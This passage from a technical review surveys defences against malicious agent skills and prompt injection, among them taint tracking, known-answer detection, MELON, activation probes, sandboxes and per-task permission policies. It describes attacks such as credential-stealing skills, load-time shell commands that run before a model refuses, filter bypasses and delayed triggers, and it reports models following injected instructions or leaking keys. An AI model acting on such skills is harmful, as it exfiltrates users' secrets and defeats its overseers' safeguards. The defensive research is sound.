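- The confidentiality policy forbids data from a sensitive file to reach any outside address that isn't on an approved list.
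- The integrity policy forbids the skill to write outside approved folders, or to install or run programs from untrusted sources.

### From auth.json to the network

Suppose the operator has put auth.json on the sensitive list, and the file-tidying skill makes the agent compress the file before sending it. SkillDetonate would follow the data like this:

1. The agent opens auth.json. The file layer returns #data7 and records that this marker stands for a sensitive file.
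2. The harness adds #data7 to the model's context.
3. The model makes a tool call that writes #data7 into a new file called review.txt. Because the call contains the marker, review.txt gets the sensitive label.
4. A compression program reads review.txt and writes review.gz. The text #data7 is no longer visible in the compressed file, but the label carries over because the program read a labelled file.
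5. An upload program reads review.gz and contacts an address that isn't on the approved list. SkillDetonate reports a breach of the confidentiality policy.

The recipient gets only a compressed marker, and the tester gets a record linking the upload to auth.json. An operating-system log without labels would show one program opening a sensitive file and another contacting the network, which could also happen when a harmless skill logs in to a service.

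The result depends heavily on the operator's lists. If auth.json weren't on the sensitive list, it would appear not to exist, and the forwarding rule would have nothing to send. If the folder the user wants to tidy weren't on the approved list, the skill could breach the integrity policy just by moving photographs. If the list of approved addresses included a popular file-sharing site, an attacker could receive stolen files through an account there.

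SkillDetonate also lets the agent connect directly to the internet, since it can detect labelled data leaving without decrypting the traffic. This detection protects the user's secrets but not necessarily other people's computers. A skill that installed something like WannaCry could contact strangers' machines, so an operator would want further limits on the network.

### How well SkillDetonate did

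Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of skills with planted attacks. They used three sets of 150 malicious skills, one with the originals and two with disguised versions. SkillDetonate caught 98.0, 96.7 and 95.3 percent of them, an average of 96.7 percent. The paper also reports an average of 94.8 percent, which includes a fourth set where SkillDetonate caught 89.3 percent. The fourth set is arguably the fairest test, because other researchers developed the method used to disguise its skills.

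SkillDetonate caught 87.6 percent of real malicious skills in their original form and an average of 87.3 percent across the originals and two disguised sets. Most of the misses occurred because the agent read the instructions but did not carry them out. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6 percent of the originals but only about 10 percent of the disguised skills.

The real-world recall figure leaves out some difficult cases. Ji and colleagues started with 703 real malicious skills and kept the 622 whose effects they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. That's reasonable for testing the detector, but a marketplace would also have to handle the other 81. If SkillDetonate missed all of them, its recall across all 703 would fall to about 78 percent.

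SkillDetonate raised three false alarms in 150 tests of benign benchmark skills (50 skills, each in three versions), a rate of 2 percent. Even if the 150 results were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. Ji and colleagues give no separate false-positive rate for ordinary marketplace skills, which may have more legitimate reasons to use credentials and the network.

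Without taint tracking, SkillDetonate caught almost as many malicious skills, but its false-positive rate rose from 2 to 16 percent because it could no longer distinguish using a secret from sending it away. Without closure lift, recall fell from 95 to 30 percent on skills that unpacked their real instructions during the run, but didn't change on the original skills.

SkillDetonate used an average of about 14,100 tokens and 153 seconds per skill. That's far fewer tokens than SkillSentry's 195,000, partly because SkillDetonate runs each skill once and doesn't compare runs with and without the skill. Repeating the run 30 times to catch rarer behavior would take more than an hour per skill.

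### Steps that the agent skips

SkillDetonate needs the harmful action to happen inside the sandbox. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They ask the test agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to use the skill with harmless inputs and to skip any step that would access real credentials, send data away, or run unknown code from the internet. The agent records each skipped step and the reason for skipping it, then continues with the rest of the task.

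For the file-tidying skill, the agent would sort the files but skip the upload, and it would mention the forwarding rule in its notes. The sandbox separately records system calls (programs' requests to the operating system), network traffic and changes to files. Skipping the upload is safer than allowing it, but skipping steps can hide later stages of an attack. For example, if the agent refuses to download a second set of instructions, the trace won't show what they contain.

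The agent's notes are statements by a model, so Truong-Le and colleagues try to trace each one to its source. If the agent writes that it refused to transmit credentials, this doesn't show that any were transmitted, or even that the skill contained an instruction to transmit them. But if the instruction appears in one of the skill's files, the note is evidence of what the skill was meant to do.

The system then adjusts a danger score from 0 to 100 according to the strength of the evidence. A high-severity pattern starts at 100. If the only evidence is a remark that nothing in the skill supports, the system multiplies the score by 0.45 and caps it at 25, below the threshold of 35 for calling a skill malicious. The score is 70 for an intention found in the skill's own text, 85 for a dangerous step that the agent found there and skipped, and 100 if the sandbox records the action itself. Truong-Le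 and colleagues haven't tested how much their results depend on these numbers.

A group of language models then reads the skill, the static findings and the evidence from the trial run, and gives the final verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues tested this on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, changing only the evidence that the models received. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious:

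F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Text and trial-run evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Text and both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Evidence from the trial run made the biggest difference, helping the models catch nine more malicious skills and avoid 16 false alarms. Static findings alone made the models so reluctant to flag anything that they missed most of the malicious skills. When the models also had evidence from the run, the same findings added five correct detections. That is a small difference, and the team didn't repeat the runs, so the rise from 0.85 to 0.89 could be luck.

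The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from watching the skill run. The trial-run evidence includes Opus's reasons for skipping steps, so the other models got the opinion of a capable model that had already read the skill. In a fairer comparison, Opus would read the skill and write its concerns without running anything.

Tracing evidence to its source didn't prevent every mistake. One benign skill for looking up research included instructions to install a tool with a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. The skill also used a key to log in to an online service, as many benign skills do. Its trial-run score was only 27.5, and one of the system's findings described the installation as harmless. The system still judged the skill to be malware, with a final score of 92.

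### Three flags in ten

These tests used a far higher proportion of malicious skills than a marketplace would contain. If half the skills are malicious and a detector has 87 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate, about 98 percent of the skills it flags are malicious. On a marketplace where almost every skill is benign, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

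If π is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 in their ClawHub study, so π is about 0.95 percent. The table applies this value to the results for SkillDetonate on real skills, Lan and Xiao's RSA, and Truong-Le and colleagues' full system.

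| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 87% | 2% | 545 | 1,311 | 29% |
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 552 | 5,242 | 10% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8.3% | 533 | 5,461 | 9% |

About three in ten of SkillDetonate's flags would be correct, compared with about one in ten for RSA, although the two tools have almost the same recall. For half of SkillDetonate's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would need to be about 0.8 percent.

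The calculation is only illustrative because it mixes datasets. The 627 malicious skills are a minimum count from one marketplace on one day, while the recall and false-positive rates come from other collections. For SkillDetonate, the two rates also come from different collections from each other. Uncertainty in its false-positive rate alone could put the share of correct flags anywhere from about one in eight to just over half. The result also depends on the share of skills that are malicious. Without the two accounts that published most of the malicious skills, only about one in twenty of SkillDetonate's flags would be correct.

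Someone would therefore have to review the flags, and a recorded path from a sensitive file to an outside address is much quicker to check than a verdict alone. A clean result makes it less likely that a skill is malicious but doesn't rule it out. On the same assumptions, about one in 790 of the skills that SkillDetonate passed would be malicious, compared with one in 106 before testing.

Scanning first would make the trial runs much more useful. Zhao and colleagues' static scanner, SCS, flagged 2,473 of the ClawHub skills, including the 627 malicious ones. If SkillDetonate tested only the flagged skills, with the same error rates, it would catch 545 malicious skills and raise about 37 false alarms, so roughly 94 percent of its flags would be correct. The runs would take just over four days on one machine, compared with 117 days for the whole marketplace.

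The 94 percent is probably optimistic, because the benign skills that look dangerous to a scanner may also be the ones most likely to breach SkillDetonate's policies. Scanning first also means that a malicious skill the scanner misses never gets a trial run. A marketplace could estimate how many it is missing by also running a random sample of the unflagged skills. A thousand runs would take less than two days on one machine.

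## Detecting hidden instructions by comparing model runs

When an agent is only meant to read a text, such as an email, it shouldn't follow any instructions in it, even harmless ones. A defender can test for instructions by giving a model a task with a known result, adding the untrusted text, and checking whether the result changes. Unlike a classifier trained on past attacks, this test doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that such classifiers wrongly flag many legitimate questions about prompt injection.

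### Repeating a secret key

The simplest version is known-answer detection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the following procedure:

1. Generate a random secret key, such as seven letters.
2. Write an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. Add the untrusted text and send everything to a model, which acts as the detector.
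4. If the key appears in the output, treat the text as clean. If it doesn't, treat the text as contaminated.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a sentence from a film review. When the detector reads the sentence alone, it repeats the key. When the researchers add an instruction to classify a second review as positive or negative, the detector answers "negative" and leaves out the key. The added instruction is harmless, but the missing key shows that the detector followed it.

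In the 2023 study, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the detector on texts from seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarising. Against an attack that combined several known tricks, known-answer detection missed at most 12 percent of injections on any task and flagged at most 7 percent of clean texts. When asked directly whether a text was safe to pass on, GPT-4 caught nearly every injection but also flagged between 15 and 93 percent of clean texts, depending on the task.

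Known-answer detection did much worse against some simpler attacks. On texts from a grammar-correction task, it missed 53 to 86 percent of injections from three of the four other attacks tested. For the attack it missed most often, GPT-4 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 88 percent of the missed cases. In those cases, the model repeated the key when given the test instruction but obeyed the injected text when given the real task.

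### Training a more vulnerable detector

DataSentinel trains its detector to follow injected instructions, whereas developers normally train models to resist them. A detector that follows almost any instruction is more likely to leave the key out of its output when a text contains an injection. Only the detector becomes more vulnerable, and it has no tools, so an injection can't make it do any damage.

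The training is a game between a simulated attacker and the detector. Each round has three steps:

1. The trainer picks one task from a collection of 500 as the injected task and treats the others as ordinary tasks.
2. The simulated attacker adjusts a string of characters that joins each ordinary text to the injected task. It looks for a string that makes the deployed model do the injected task while the detector still repeats the key.
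3. The trainer adjusts the detector so that it becomes less likely to repeat the key after these contaminated texts, but remains likely to repeat it after clean ones.

Both sides use a loss, ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a particular output. The attacker tries to minimise

ℓ(key) + α × ℓ(injected task)

where the first loss comes from the detector and the second from the deployed model. The trainer then tries to minimise

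−(average ℓ(key) on contaminated texts) + β × (average ℓ(key) on clean texts)

The constants α and β set the balance between the two goals on each side, and both are normally 1.

Suppose the detector at first gives the key a probability of 0.9 on both kinds of text. Each loss is about 0.11, so the trainer's total, the clean loss minus the contaminated loss, is 0. If training lowers the probability to 0.05 on contaminated texts and raises it to 0.98 on clean ones, the losses become 3.00 and 0.02 and the total falls to −2.98. The attacker then looks for a new string that makes the detector output the key again, and the next round starts. Liu and colleagues found that three rounds were enough.

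The DataSentinel paper compares its method with ordinary known-answer detection, using the small open model Mistral-7B as the detector for both. The ranges in the table show how the results varied across tasks.

| Test | Known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Injections missed, existing optimised attack | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Injections missed, attack optimised against the detector | 18–53% | 0–6% |
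| The same, when the attacker's task matches the user's | 93% | 87% |

The attacker in the last two rows knew everything about the detector except the key. DataSentinel performed well except when the user and the attacker both wanted the model to judge whether a review was positive. In that case, changing the words of the review can be enough to change the answer, and a test for hidden instructions can't be expected to catch an attack that doesn't use one.

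DataSentinel flagged one of 700 clean texts, so its true false-positive rate on similar texts is probably below 1 percent. But these texts were short, such as text messages and single sentences. Real web pages are longer and full of harmless instructions to subscribe, log in or click, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag benign instructions.

DataSentinel needs little computing time. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, while the deployed model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. The one-off training took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

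### What AgentDojo measures

DataSentinel's tests mostly involve a single answer to a single text. To test whether a defence protects an agent with tools, researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office applications. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user task, such as summarising emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider.

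The attacker's text sits where an agent would come across it during its work, such as in an email or a file. After each run, ordinary software checks the state of the simulated applications to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or transferring money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model as the judge.

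AgentDojo produces three main figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
- The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent fully carries out the attacker's task.

A defender needs all three, because an agent that refuses to do anything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

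### Running the agent without the user's request

MELON compares two runs of the same agent, one with the user's request and one without it. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from something the agent read. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this method on AgentDojo in *MELON*.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send her calendar to an outside address. MELON would work as follows:

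1. The agent reads some emails and proposes its next tool call. MELON holds the call before the harness can execute it.
2. MELON prepares a second prompt containing everything the tools have returned so far. It leaves out the agent's earlier actions and replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The same model responds to the second prompt. If the emails were clean, it should simply write a summary. Here it proposes to send the calendar, and MELON stores that proposed call without executing it.
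4. MELON compares the held call with every stored call, including those from earlier steps. If any pair is similar enough, it stops the agent. Otherwise, the harness executes the held call and the process repeats.

If the held call only opens another email, it doesn't match a stored call and the agent continues. If the agent later tries to send the calendar to the outside address, that call matches the stored one and MELON stops it. MELON has to keep the stored calls because an agent may finish some of the user's work before it follows the injected instruction. The masked run has no such work, so the injected call tends to appear earlier there.

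Two calls can have the same purpose but different details, so MELON doesn't require an exact match. It turns each call into a short description, and a separate model converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two lists a and b, the similarity is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. MELON raises an alert above 0.8. For emails it compares the recipients and ignores the message text, which an attacker's instruction could easily cause to vary.

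### MELON's results and cost

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o against the most successful of four attacks. With the tool filter, the model first selects which tools the task needs, and the harness blocks the rest.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 54% | 51% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 84% | 69% | 29% |
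| Tool filter | 66% | 61% | 7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge of the text | 81% | 11% | 3% |
| MELON | 68% | 33% | 1% |
| MELON and repeating the request | 76% | 52% | 1% |

MELON let through only six of the 629 attacks, but it also reduced the number of user tasks completed without an attack from 78 to 66 out of 97. During an attack, MELON stops the whole run when it finds a match, so the user's task is usually left unfinished. An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop the agent from working. Repeating the user's request recovers much of the lost utility, presumably because the agent tries to follow the injected instruction less often.

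MELON performed similarly on two other models, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Averaged over the four attacks, the attack success rate with MELON was about 1 percent on both models, compared with 16 percent on o3-mini and 29 percent on Llama-3.3-70B without a defence. The tool filter, which looked competitive on GPT-4o, blocked so many tools on these two models that they completed only 4 percent of ordinary tasks.

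MELON runs the model twice at each step, which roughly doubles the cost of using a model through a paid service. The two runs can happen in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait twice as long.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73 percent of them, the attacker wanted to change what the agent told the user, for instance to make it recommend an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect this. In another 15 percent, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted and used it directly, while the masked run made a new call to fetch it. MELON missed the rest because the model made up information or called tools that didn't exist.

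### How much the proof guarantees

The full title of the MELON paper describes the defence as "provable". The proof concerns a version with n different neutral prompts, such as requests to check grammar or translate the content. Each prompt gives a similarity score, and the detector raises an alert if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If harmless actions have an expected score of μ, below θ, then

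P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

A matching formula gives an upper bound on the chance of missing an attack, provided malicious actions have an expected score above θ. With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.3, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03 percent.

The formula is a standard result about averages of independent measurements, and it doesn't show that real attacks meet its conditions. An attacker can look for text that the agent obeys but that produces low scores in the masked runs. If the expected score falls below the threshold, adding more prompts makes the detector more likely to miss the attack. Running 100 masked prompts at every step would also take far more computation than running one, as Zhu and colleagues did in their main experiments.

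### Comparing a model's internal states

A model may react to an instruction internally even if its output doesn't change. As it reads, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) uses these activations to detect "task drift", in which text the model has read causes it to deviate from the user's task.

They record the activations at the last token of the prompt twice, first with only the user's task and then with the untrusted text added. The difference between the two is the activation delta:

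Δ = activations(task + text) − activations(task)

A simple classifier then multiplies each number in Δ by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text contains an injected task. The researchers fit the weights using examples with known answers and don't have to change the language model.

The training examples combined questions and paragraphs from a reading-comprehension dataset. Some paragraphs had another task, such as a trivia question, inserted at the beginning, middle or end. The training data contained no malicious instructions, but the test data included them, along with programming tasks and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The full dataset has more than 500,000 examples.

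Abdelnabi and colleagues report the results as ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. On six open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier reached at least 0.99 when it used a suitable layer. It reached only 0.62 to 0.83 with the first layer, which suggests that the signal depends more on meaning than on individual words.

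In another experiment that supports this, some paragraphs instructed the model to answer a question, and others contained the same question as a natural part of the text. On the smallest model, an early layer distinguished the two kinds with a score of 0.58, barely better than guessing, while a later layer scored 0.997.

The activation method's score fell to 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, more languages and subtler injections. A commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. The activation method reached 0.989 after retraining on such data.

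A detector with an AUC of 0.934 may catch only about half as many contaminated texts as one with an AUC of 0.99. If the scores for clean and contaminated texts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that flagged 1 percent of clean texts would catch 83 percent of contaminated ones at an AUC of 0.99, but 42 percent at 0.934. Real scores may be distributed differently, so an operator would need to measure these rates on their own documents.

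The method also requires access to the model's activations. Anyone running an open model can read them, and so can the company running a closed one, but a customer who only receives text through an online service usually can't. The customer could run the test on an open model instead, but that would measure the text's effect on a different model.

### A different model or a different question

The risk of using a detector that differs from the deployed model depends on why they differ. DataSentinel's detector is deliberately easy to influence, and it missed at most 1 percent of injections that the attacker had optimised for four deployed models not used in its training. The risk is greater when a small detector can't understand the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an encoded instruction affects only a model that can decode it, so a weak detector could pass a text that a stronger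 agent would understand and obey.

Using the deployed model as its own detector doesn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues tried this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections. An attack optimised against known-answer detection got past it 99 percent of the time with one model and 95 percent with the other. Most of these texts then failed to control the deployed model, but 5 and 4 percent succeeded. The test and the real task differed only in the instruction before the text, which told the model to repeat a key in the test and to look for hateful language in the task.

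*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural flaw that fine-tuning and adversarial training can't easily fix. DataSentinel relies on both, so it may not do as well against new attacks as it did against those in its own paper. More generally, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* by adapting their attacks to each one. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

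### Instructions that wait for the user

All these tests detect only effects that have already happened, so they can miss a dormant instruction. If an email contains an instruction to act only after the user says thank you, a detector that has just received a secret key may still repeat the key correctly.

MELON repeats its comparison at every step, but that may not catch an injected instruction that waits for the user to say thank you. When the user does, the agent makes the harmful call in the original run. The masked run leaves out the user's words, so the condition isn't met and the agent may not make a matching call. MELON relies on injected actions being independent of the user, and an attacker can break that assumption by making the user's message the trigger.

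Activation deltas might do better, because Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar signals whether or not the model carried out the injected task. A delayed instruction might therefore show up in the activations before the model acts on it. But the tasks in their main test set were meant to be done immediately, so this is only a possibility.

A masked run can also miss an ordinary instruction by chance. Repeating the comparison would reduce these misses but take more model calls and create more opportunities for false alarms.

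### Instructions the user wants

MELON's false alarms show how hard it would be to use these methods on skills. It stopped nine of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to find and carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as the items on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues rightly argue that these are real security risks because nobody had checked the instructions. But the user still wanted the agent to follow them, and MELON couldn't distinguish a normal to-do list from a malicious one.

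Newer tests include more cases of this kind. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent may need them to finish its work. A defence that blocks every third-party instruction would do badly on such tasks even if it stopped every attack.

A known-answer test could flag the file-tidying skill because its text makes the model start organising files, but it would flag an honest version for the same reason. Comparing runs with and without the skill, as SkillSentry does, can still show what the skill changes, but the tester needs a separate rule for which changes are acceptable.

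These methods suit the material that a skill brings in better. For example, when an agent uses a skill to summarise news articles, a defender could treat the skill's instructions as part of the user's request and mask both in MELON's second run. Any tool call that still appears would probably have come from one of the articles.

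## Limiting files, network access and tools

A defender who can't tell whether a skill is safe can still limit the damage it could do. If the agent running the file-tidying skill has no network connection, auth.json stays on the computer whether the model follows the forwarding rule, misreads it or never opens the file that contains it.

Isolation, such as a container or a virtual machine, can enforce a limit like this. A container gives programs their own view of the files and network but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let a program escape. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, which makes escape harder but uses more memory and starts more slowly.

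Isolation also covers code that the model writes. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes PandasAI, a library that turned users' questions about data into Python code and ran it. PandasAI filtered out dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's security testers got past the filter by using functions that trusted libraries had imported from elsewhere. The maintainers released a fix in July 2024, and by November the testers had found another bypass. NVIDIA recommends running each piece of generated code in its own sandbox and using filters only as an extra precaution.

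Complete isolation would make the file-tidying skill useless, because the user wants the real files sorted. In *GoEX*, an early design for software that carries out agents' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that containers are not enough when the task is to change the user's own environment. The defender has to allow the effects that the task requires.

### Four limits on the file-tidying skill

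The agent needs access to the downloads folder and read-only access to the skill's own folder. If the sandbox contains nothing else, the agent can't reach login keys or browser data elsewhere on the disk. It could still read a copy of auth.json in the downloads folder. If the user only wants files sorted by name and date, the harness can prevent this by offering tools that list and move the user's files without opening them.

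Sorting files needs no network access, so the tools should have none. The harness may still need to reach a model on its provider's server, which is a good reason to keep the harness outside the sandbox and run only the tools inside. A skill that tracks prices needs some websites, and an operator can give it a list of approved addresses. Such lists are coarse. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same web domain. An agent logged in to read posts might therefore also be able to publish a stolen password.

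Patil and colleagues suggest protecting credentials by giving the model a dummy key while the surrounding software keeps the real one. If a prompt makes the model reveal its key, the attacker gets a worthless string. But the model can still misuse the account without seeing the real key, because the software logs in on its behalf. The real key should therefore have few permissions, such as permission to read email but not send it.

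Limits on time and spending stop an agent from running all night or making a thousand purchases, but they do little to prevent data theft. A 5-kilobyte credentials file takes about 4 milliseconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, so no practical time limit would prevent the upload.

### Commands that run while a skill loads

A skill's scripts are ordinary programs, and some of its commands can run before the model reads the skill's text. Claude Code lets a skill's author include shell commands whose output becomes part of that text, for example to insert a list of recent code changes. The harness runs these commands while loading the skill, then passes the finished text to the model.

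Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows how this can defeat a cautious model. The researchers started with Clawsights, a real skill that offered to rank Claude Code users on a leaderboard. It instructed the agent to fetch the user's GitHub login token and upload it with a usage report. The researchers redirected the upload to their own server and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused.

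A later version of the attack put the theft in the commands that the harness runs while loading the skill, so they had finished before the model saw it. Opus said it would not execute the skill, but the harness had already run the commands.

A tester who began recording only after the skill had loaded would see the refusal but miss the theft, so the sandbox and the recorder have to cover loading as well as the model's tool calls. Organisations can also turn these commands off in Claude Code's managed settings, including for skills in a downloaded code project. Claude Code can load such a skill from the project's folders once the developer trusts the project, so the developer may never have chosen to install it.

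Datadog Security Labs later tried the version with the theft in its written instructions on the newer Opus 4.7, and the model consistently ran it without identifying the theft. The researchers caution that they observed this in their tests and can't guarantee how any model version will behave. Blocking unapproved network addresses would have stopped the upload in all of these tests, as long as the block also applied during loading.

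### Planting values and looking for them

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, to connect to servers that offer tools. A legitimate tool can still return a password to the model, and another tool can then send it to an attacker.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for such leaks. The scanner, now called SandScope, works in four main steps.

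1. It plants unique values in environment variables, in files in a test folder, and in the details of the tool calls it will make.
2. It runs the tool, if possible in WebAssembly, a portable code format. A WebAssembly program can reach only what the operator grants it, such as one folder. If the tool can't run this way, SandScope starts it as an ordinary program.
3. It collects the parts of the tool's output that a harness would probably pass to the model.
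4. It searches that text for the planted values or fragments of them, including versions in a few common encodings.

If a value from an environment variable appears in the output, SandScope reports the source and where the value appeared. SandScope doesn't simulate an agent's whole task, so it could test a tool that the file-tidying skill uses but not the forwarding rule in the skill's text.

On 30 programs written for the evaluation, SandScope found 16 of 18 planted problems and raised no false alarms on the other 12. With only 12 harmless programs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 22 percent. Tan and colleagues also collected 100 popular MCP projects and prepared 91 for testing, but only 35 completed a scan. Most of the others failed to build or start.

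In a second pass with more varied calls, 33 of the 35 ran again, and 12 returned planted values where a model would see them. Some of these results are harmless, such as one tool repeating an invalid input in its error message. In four projects, the scan also found network activity that SandScope had not predicted from the tool descriptions.

WebAssembly protects only tools compiled or adapted for it, and most of the real projects ran as ordinary programs. Tan and colleagues recommend running those programs in a separate sandbox, such as a Docker container. A clean SandScope scan is also weak evidence of safety, because SandScope can't detect a secret that a tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised, though SkillDetonate's labels would survive compression.

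### Permissions for one task

The right limits change with the task. Sending an email is the whole point of one request and a sign of theft in another. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that gives an agent a separate policy for each task. The policy is a list of rules about tools and the details of each call. For the file-tidying skill, a simplified version might be:

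```
allow list_files when folder is "~/Downloads"
allow move_file when source and destination are inside "~/Downloads"
```

Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It would therefore block an upload of auth.json even if no rule mentioned uploads. Progent can then end the run, ask the user, or return an error so the agent can continue with permitted work.

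Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The agent may later need permissions that the policy doesn't grant. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists, and the agent learns that it has to post a summary to Slack only after it opens the email. An attacker could use a malicious email to argue for a new permission in the same way.

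Progent handles this by treating tighter and looser policies differently. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically. For example, restricting Slack messages to Alice would take effect automatically, but adding an upload tool would need approval from the user or from a rule the user has set.

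With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on the ASB benchmark. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In the same AgentDojo comparison, DataSentinel, the detector trained to be easy to influence, raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

Shi and colleagues approved every request for more permissions in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent therefore depends on how well the model chose the permissions, not on the approval step. When they kept the first policy throughout, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who always notices an unrestricted payment tool or a malicious address, and real users will be less reliable. Only 6 percent of policy changes needed approval,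 which should at least help a reviewer stay attentive.

Progent's main overhead is extra calls to a model, to write the first policy and to consider changing it after tool calls. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or money these calls take.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that automatic updates depend too heavily on the wording of the model's instructions. It recommends using a separate model, isolated from the agent, to evaluate updates. The solver addresses part of this objection because a manipulated model can't loosen a policy without approval. But a model also writes the first policy, and the solver has nothing to compare it with.

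This weakness matters more for skills than for web pages. A model given only the request to tidy a folder has no reason to allow uploads, but if it also treats the skill as a trusted description of the job, it may allow them because of the forwarding rule.

### A sandbox for each tool call

Progent checks a tool call's name and arguments, but not what the tool's code then does. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, give the example of a tool that is supposed to write a file but also sends usage statistics over the network. Those statistics might be sensitive if the tool is working with a company's private code.

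Their solution combines code analysis with small sandboxes inside the tool. First, software analyses the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or sending data. The developer then wraps each effect in a sandbox that accepts new limits with every call, and the analysis checks that every effect is sandboxed. When the agent requests a call, the user's software compares the list of effects with the current policy and sends the tool its limits, such as permission to write in one folder.

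Analysis alone would be too strict. It can't determine in advance which folder a call will name, so it would have to reject any tool that might write outside the permitted one. Using only the sandboxes would require trusting every developer to install them properly.

The team tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a version the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect. In one, a developer asks the agent to copy a configuration file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. Both steps are ordinary, but if the file contains a secret key, publishing the project leaks it. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked a key this way with no attacker involved.

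| Protection | Wanted versions allowed (of 3) | Unwanted versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each call | 3 | 3 |

In the GitHub scenario, the combined system can hide the configuration file from the publishing tool and still let the tool publish the rest of the project. A fixed sandbox has to either allow GitHub or block it, whatever the file contains.

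Adam and colleagues chose the scenarios themselves, and six cases on one tool server can show only that the idea works. They also assumed that something else would supply the right policy for each call, which includes knowing that a particular file contains a secret. Supplying that policy may be the hardest part of the problem. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and developers have to change their code to use it. The team hasn't measured how much it slows the tools down.

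### Approval and undo

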